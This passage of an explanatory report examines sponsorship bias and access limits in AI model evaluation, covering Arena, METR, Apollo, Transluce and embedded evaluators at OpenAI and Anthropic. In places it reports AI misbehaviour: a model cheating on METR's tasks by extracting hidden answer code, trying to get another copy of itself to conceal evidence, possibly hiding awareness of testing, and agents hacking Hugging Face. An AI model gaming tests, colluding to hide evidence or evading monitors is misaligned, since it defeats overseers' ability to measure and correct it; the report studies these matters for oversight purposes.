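Developers also get data from Arena, because a company that runs its own model for the site receives every question visitors ask that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

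Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, and put it at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' own total rises to nearly 39% when it includes models whose weights anyone can download.

To see how much Arena data might help, the team trained three copies of a small model on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% of it and kept everything else the same.

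| Arena data in training | Wins against a rival model on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the model's win rate on questions like Arena's but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena replied that this was not a test on its leaderboard, because the 500 questions were fixed and an AI model judged the answers. So we can't use the experiment to estimate how many places a developer could gain on the leaderboard. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without improving on another, but not that any company trained its models this way.

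### What Arena changed, and what it sells

Arena adopted some of the proposed reforms. It began a public list of retired models in June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The April 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that releases a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

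The main proposals were to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither. Its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let developers test multiple versions within the limits of its systems and receive the results privately. Readers still don't learn how many versions a company tried.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena said it was taking on the role of a neutral third party that checks whether AI is safe in real use. It has added a ranking of how often models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements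 to the wrong source or falsely say they have finished a task. Some of the companies whose models it ranks may now be its customers, which is a plausible source of bias, though none of these accounts shows that payment has changed a ranking.

An evaluator that sells training data to developers can favour its customers without meaning to. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* demonstrates this with two AI models standing in for rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set. Then both "companies" judged the new models' answers to 805 other questions. The first company preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while its rival preferred that model 39% of the time. Neither had leaked any test questions. AI models are known to favour their own style of writing, so human judges might show a smaller effect. The researchers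 propose that evaluators publish their financial ties to developers.

### What disclosure alone achieves

Experiments in other fields suggest that such statements may do less than people hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who had a better look, sent them suggestions.

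When the advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses and the guessers did not know this, they suggested about $20. When the guessers did know, the advisers suggested about $24. The guessers discounted this advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than when they did not know about the conflict. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the guessers had been warned.

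The experiment was a game between strangers, and the advisers had no reputation to protect, whereas Epoch or Arena would lose a lot if caught exaggerating. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure is harmless.

Doctors seem to take disclosed funding into account. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent made-up trial summaries to American internists, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a public funder) or no funder. The odds that a doctor was willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as when it named the public funder. This difference was about as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

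It is reasonable to trust sponsored studies somewhat less, given how sponsored drug trials have turned out. But readers who discount all of them equally will trust the weak ones too much and the good ones too little. Sponsors then have less reason to pay for better methods, because readers will discount their studies just as much either way.

Telling contributors about a developer's involvement differs from telling readers because contributors can act on the information without estimating the size of any bias. A mathematician who knew that OpenAI would own her problem could have refused to write it or asked for other terms.

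The most useful disclosures let readers correct the score. If a company says it tested 27 similar versions with 1,000 votes each, readers can subtract about 22 points from the winner's score. They can't calculate a correction just from knowing that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and would need the results on problems OpenAI has never seen.

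## Tests of AI models before release, under the developer's contract

Epoch could run its own test of o3 because OpenAI had released the model to the public. Evaluators who want to find a danger before release need the developer to give them access, so they have to accept its terms. Any sponsorship bias in their tests would probably make models look less dangerous than they are.

The first arrangements gave outsiders few rights. In early 2023 METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers can control them, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation, and with no right to share its findings outside the companies. By mid-2026 METR had much better access and published its results,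 but OpenAI still had to approve the text.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. It calls them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. Under these terms, assessors may use their results non-commercially for research and academic publication if they reveal nothing confidential and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its approval to those grounds.

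The definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce, and any work the assessor creates or discovers by using them. Another excerpt adds the assessor's work product in general and the terms of the contract. So an assessor who finds that an unreleased model can break into a defended network can't publish that finding without permission.

These limits loosen when the model comes out, because the definition covers only versions still unreleased on the planned publication date. If OpenAI refused approval, the assessor could wait for the release and repeat her test on the public model. But she could not repeat a test that required a version without protections or access to the model's raw reasoning, since customers normally get neither. Those kinds of access are among the most useful for finding dangers, so OpenAI can block some of the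 best evidence for the longest time. Under the terms in one excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models as payment, and says payment never depends on the results. Paying regardless of results removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors still have a reason to please it if they want to be invited back.

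### Evaluators who refuse the money

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It also promises that its assessments will disclose any conflict of interest it couldn't remove. Even with this policy, METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

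METR accepts free tokens, the units of text that developers use to bill for their models, and calls the amount significant. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it checked 385 attempts at its longer tasks for cheating, and it allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt. Those attempts used at most 12.3 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $25,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, so the total gift must be larger. It could probably afford to buy the tokens for its tests, but it would still depend on the developer for the model itself.

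Staff are another link between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and must compete with them on pay. A researcher who might want a job at OpenAI in two years has a personal reason not to annoy it, whatever their employer's rules on donations. This is only a plausible risk, but drug trials were found to have more favorable results when the lead investigator had ties to the drug's maker, which is a reason to take it seriously.

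Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues instead in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Few groups could raise $71 million in gifts. If every evaluator refused company money, there would probably be fewer evaluators, much as the unpaid terms of the Meta election project kept out academics who couldn't afford to work for free. Apollo also has a conflict-of-interest policy, but the policy can't change the fact that developers decide whether to hire Apollo again.

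### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), are government bodies, so they don't need developers' money. But they test unreleased models by agreement with the developers, and public funding doesn't seem to get them better terms. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

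The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

A government can put more pressure on a developer than a nonprofit can. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model went through a government access process that delayed its wider release. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer networks. OpenAI was also working with the US administration on a process for future releases. A developer that helps write the rules for its own tests has some influence over those tests even when a government runs them, though it may also know best which rules are workable.

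The government testers and the nonprofits aren't fully separate either, since the UK institute is one of METR's donors.

### Which version, and for how long

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes an unusually detailed timeline of what an outside evaluator received and when.

| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4th | METR gets an early version of the model |
| 5th | METR gets a way to read that version's reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
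| 7th | OpenAI supplies a second version |
| 10th | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11th | OpenAI tells METR that the second version is final |
| 12th | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results, and that METR should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14th | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19th | METR publishes its evaluation |

The evaluation officially took two weeks, but unless METR says otherwise, the results in its report date from after the warning about the bug. METR therefore had two days to produce new results for its preliminary report, and a week until publication. It could do this because its main tests were already built and mostly automated. A team that had to design a new test, or watch people work in a laboratory, could not have started again on the 12th.

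METR also had to weigh reading the model's reasoning against keeping its tests private. The connection that gave METR access to the reasoning didn't have "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of what the evaluator sends. Any private task METR sent through it could have stayed on OpenAI's servers, and a test that the developer has a copy of no longer works as a holdout set. METR read the reasoning in only 81 runs, and doesn't say whether data retention was why. It hopes to cover all its main tests in future.

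Access had improved by the following June, although it was still black-box. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version without the usual protections, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also sent a guide to its Codex harness and answered a questionnaire.

### Information taken on trust

METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR defines a task's length as its estimate of how long a skilled person needs to do it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

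A number like this supports a conclusion about danger only if the model did its best and METR tested it properly. METR could not establish all of this alone, so it asked OpenAI for a series of assurances. OpenAI stated, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed any relevant abilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it had shared every technique it knew that would drastically improve performance;
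- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.

METR writes that it did not verify these statements and assumed they were true.

METR searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming and found none, but this result depends on the second assurance. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, METR would have found none however often the model underperformed. There is no sign that OpenAI's answers were false, but a false answer would have made the search unreliable, whether OpenAI gave it carelessly or dishonestly.

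METR also used information that readers can't see. It projected how the time horizon would grow over the next six months, with a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours, which it justified partly with confidential information from OpenAI. Outsiders can check the projection using METR's public data, but they can't check how the confidential information supports the 20-hour limit.

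The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied more heavily on the developer, because METR's own measurement broke down. The model cheated on METR's tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

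| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | about 2.7 hours | about 11.3 hours |
| Count as success | about 3.8 hours | over 270 hours |

The more generous scoring raised the estimate by about 40% for the earlier model and at least 24-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol. A third option, leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated, gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

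METR reported all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. That was the right choice, because an evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully claimed to have followed the usual method. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and that its software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. This may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and could not support it with its own test.

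### Approval of the text

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on both models. METR says in each report that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. It says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

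METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar review, and METR again says that its conclusions didn't change. METR's report on OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, also went through such a review, and METR (2025) made one material edit. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as highly dangerous, and it described OpenAI's response by comparing an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers its drafts confidential.

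Many companies would have made the same request for the same reason. But METR had marked six recommendations as urgent, and this was the only one it thought OpenAI had not fully carried out. The redaction therefore removed evidence where readers had most reason to want it. METR limited the damage by disclosing that it had cut a passage and what the passage was about. Readers of most reports can't tell whether the developer asked for a cut.

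### Fear of losing access

Fear of losing access is harder to document, because an evaluator who softened a report to stay on good terms with a developer would have little reason to admit it. Outsiders can at best look for passages that are more favorable to the developer than the evidence supports.

Some readers thought they had found one in METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objected that METR had spent a good part of a short summary on reassurance. It also reported Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far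 less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, which could mean that it noticed less or that it revealed less.

METR's argument is at least consistent. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less visibly, because they may have learned to avoid detection. The argument is weakest where it moves from clumsy to skilful misbehaviour, since a monitor that catches the first may miss the second. METR acknowledges that a test before release cannot settle this, because that would take deep access to internal systems, which some evaluators began to get on site that autumn. The passage could reflect METR's honest opinion, gratitude to a company that had been open with it, or a wish to keep receiving information, and the text does not show which.

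Confidentiality also limits what evaluators say outside their reports. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. The rule covers praise as well as criticism, so it doesn't obviously favour developers. Without something like it, companies would share less, but it means some of the best-informed outsiders can say little in public about what they know.

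### What the control group gets

How dangerous a model looks also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI has asked panels of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model without protections and judge how much it would help a novice. This method has no control group, so it doesn't measure how novices would do without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with a control group. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for up to eight weeks. The control group could search the internet, and the other group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups, so the training could not explain a difference between them. The researchers also blocked email and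 messaging, because participants who could write to an expert might not need an AI model.

The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't switch these filters off, so the companies presumably cooperated. Their cooperation would make them sponsors even if they didn't pay for the trial, but it would also have made the trial more informative.

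In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, which is a result a developer would like. But the percentages represent only about four and five people, and a trial of this size can't show much about what helps people finish a task that hardly anyone can finish. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

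The control group could use only the internet, so the test measured how much AI helps in total, not just what the newest models add. This made it a stricter test for the developers than a comparison with the previous year's models would have been. The result applies only to the models of mid-2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

### What a developer can add

The best-documented case for involving the developer is the review of gpt-oss-120b in the summer of 2025. OpenAI planned to let people download the model, so anyone would be able to train it further and remove its protections. To find out whether a malicious person could make it highly capable in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks this way, OpenAI tried to do so itself. Few outsiders could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise it instead, in what is called a methodology review.

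OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper, a description of its training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table shows eight. The ninth may be the request for clear danger criteria, which METR counts as only partly addressed.

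Some of these changes plausibly made the results more accurate. METR asked for more checks on a biology benchmark that was especially important to the verdict because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of that benchmark had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the benchmark's questions, which should have made the attempt to create a dangerous model more realistic. The corrected benchmark would tend to lower the measured danger and the added data to raise it, so the review didn't shift the result in only one direction. OpenAI made these changes before release, when they could still affect its decision.

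OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and either improve the attempt to bring out the model's dangerous abilities or add tests. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited proposals for reducing the danger. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

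The most serious gap was in what OpenAI disclosed about its threshold for "high" danger. When METR asked what result would have counted as too dangerous, OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, the reasons for them or the procedure. If only the developer can see the pre-registered thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether it changed them after seeing the results. As a compromise, METR suggests that the developer show its thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before the tests begin.

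Developers can also catch errors and supply evidence that no outsider could produce. OpenAI warned METR about the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR might not have found by itself. OpenAI also gave METR evidence that made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse. The incidents with that model happened inside the company, and outsiders learned of them only because OpenAI recorded and shared them.

Developers' advice on elicitation is less clearly a benefit. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex harness, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's harness. The two estimates come from somewhat different sets of tasks, and METR suspects that OpenAI built Codex for a different kind of work. Even so, an evaluator who had used only the developer's software would have seriously underestimated the model. Developers' advice is most useful to evaluators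 who can compare it with their own methods.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

None of the research on outside AI evaluation discussed here has measured a sponsorship effect in safety tests. The studies document limits on access, time and publication, which can bias results, and give good reasons to expect errors. They don't show how often these limits have changed a result, or by how much.

METR's evaluation reports can't isolate the effect of developer involvement, because no model is listed both with and without it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. It labels 12 as partnerships with the developer, all on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and three as having no company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Any difference in results between the two groups could therefore come from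 the models. Drug researchers avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same two drugs under different sponsors.

Differences in reporting would complicate any wider comparison. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three developers' descriptions of their chemical and biological tests with a common reporting standard. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available, but each left out some useful details that another included. When two evaluations disagree, researchers need those details to tell whether the cause was the developer's influence or an ordinary difference in method.

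The effect of the developer's review of the text would be easier to measure. Evaluators have the drafts they submitted, so they could let a trusted outsider compare them with the published versions and count the changes, including changes of tone. METR says the review did not change its conclusions in any of four cases (GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol). This is only mildly reassuring, because even if OpenAI's review changed the conclusions half the time, there would be about a 6% chance of four unchanged reports in a row. Comparing drafts also would not reveal anything that an evaluator had chosen to leave out from the start.

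## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic since autumn 2026

When METR tested OpenAI's models from outside the company, it had to take several of OpenAI's assurances on trust. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff, and can in principle check such assurances directly. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, on rather different terms.

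### The September pledges

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators because tests of a finished model come too late. In Apollo's view, some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo thinks tests of the final version could not have caught it.

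The pledges came after details of that attack alarmed the public, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In September Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days later, links to similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

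Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Altman had promised more, since a company can partner with evaluators without giving them anything like an employee's access. When OpenAI announced its pilots in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) found this plausible, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge, which he thinks the pilots don't meet. He also credited the company with voluntarily admitting credible evaluators.

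### Anthropic's evaluators

By 15 October, Anthropic had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and with Accenture, a large consulting firm and commercial partner of Anthropic.

Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and independence. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition because it takes no money from AI companies. The operational condition is harder for any embedded evaluator to meet because the work requires the developer's systems.

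Accenture is a harder case. A firm of its size could earn a lot from Anthropic without depending on it, so it might meet Anthropic's criterion and still have something to lose from a harsh report. Under the stricter test in the Forum's letter, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture would fail that test if its partnership with Anthropic counts as significant. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which could instead benefit from a harsh report because it hosts models that compete with Anthropic's.

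METR's published notes show how its terms with Anthropic changed over a few weeks. The first row describes METR's (2026) unpaid test of the model Claude Opus 5.5, for which it had ten business days of access. The second describes a short review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, done under an agreement made before the October announcement. The third comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

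| Published | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Could review and edit METR's summary | METR signed off on the final text |
| 20 October | Could veto publication and redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions, but some minor edits |
| 5 November | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

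Anthropic had less formal power over METR's text in November than in October, but it removed far more. This is probably because the October review relied on a single internal report, while the November assessment used some of the company's most sensitive data. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much control a contract gives the developer.

### METR's first results from inside Anthropic

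The November assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster research could produce dangerous models before anyone has learned to control them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed-up. Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

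METR interviewed staff and saw data that outside evaluators rarely get, including the computing power used in different kinds of training, the scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model. It concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

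METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

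Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, and the private version also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. But the public sentence left out that the company thought it might already have reached the level at which its own policy required attention. An outsider could not have noticed this omission without access to the private version.

METR openly disagreed with some of Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, went further, writing in a personal capacity that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

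It is encouraging that an embedded evaluator could publish such a disagreement, but it would be stronger evidence of independence if the finding had clearly been unwelcome to Anthropic, which isn't obvious. Amodei had already named the acceleration as his first concern in September, and Anthropic had written in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A finding that AI is doubling the speed of a company's research may worry regulators, but it may also appeal to investors. A report that Anthropic's staff had ignored a serious warning would be a harder test of the arrangement.

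### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic let METR freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, including any that might stop research from speeding up further. One of METR's central conclusions is that it saw no such bottleneck, and readers have to take this on trust.

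Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its general reasons for secrecy are that some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are sound, but they overlap here. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could make the race between developers more dangerous and would also help its competitors catch up, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic made a borderline redaction for safety or for profit.

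The redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Other experts might interpret the material differently if they could see it.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on evaluators' private judgment. She argued that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods for evaluators to apply or many standardised claims for them to verify. Researchers can develop such methods only if they can see and criticise one another's evidence. On this view, an evaluator who reads everything but publishes only a verdict may inform the public about one company while doing little to improve the next evaluation.

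Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read evidence withheld from the public without needing the company's permission.

### The four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Their work covers how models behave during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice if the models misbehaved.

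- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
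- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work is the least like an independent evaluation. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might make another offer, and the Forum's conditions about ownership do not cover possible future owners.

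### Transluce's agreement, term by term

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

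Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is an improvement on Meta's election project, where only the outside observer reported a refused request. A developer may also be less likely to refuse a reasonable request if the refusal will be made public. As at Meta, though, evaluators can't request tests they don't know about.

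Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI is still a sponsor in the broad sense because it provides the computing power, devices, infrastructure and workspace. The planned follow-up seems a larger source of bias than the free computing. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while still negotiating the second, more valuable project.

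OpenAI also has to approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, since these people will see valuable secrets. But "conflict of interest" is broad and could include a history of publicly criticising OpenAI. Meta had no veto over the academics who studied it. It would help if Transluce also reported how many people OpenAI had rejected and why, as it will for refused access.

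Transluce owns the report and has editorial control. OpenAI receives it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published a year earlier required assessors to get its written approval to publish at all, so the new terms look better for the evaluator. The word "request" leaves some doubt about who decides if the two disagree. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the published terms name nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation who could settle a dispute.

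Under the strictest term, Transluce may study internal-only models but may not publish any results related to them. This removes much of the public benefit of embedding, since the argument for it was that serious dangers can arise in models the public has never seen. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch nearly all deception in a released model but miss half of it in a more capable internal one. Its public report could describe only the first finding. The report would be accurate, but readers would probably conclude from it that the tests work.

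Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so it might be able to warn readers in a case like this. But Transluce mentions this right in connection with redactions, and the published terms do not make clear how much it could say about an internal-only model. If the study included only one such model, even saying "we found something important that we can't discuss" might reveal too much.

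The committee will get the complete, unredacted findings. This is a valuable safeguard because bad news will reach the people formally responsible for safety without passing through the managers it might embarrass. But if the committee read about the failing tests and did nothing, the public would have no obvious way to find out.

No results from these pilots had appeared by early December. Transluce's six-week pilot will end around mid-January 2027. On 5 December, METR's front page listed no report from the November pilots, though it did list earlier work on OpenAI, including a test of the company's internal monitoring and a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

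### What evaluators may learn from staff

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters most for an embedded team. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

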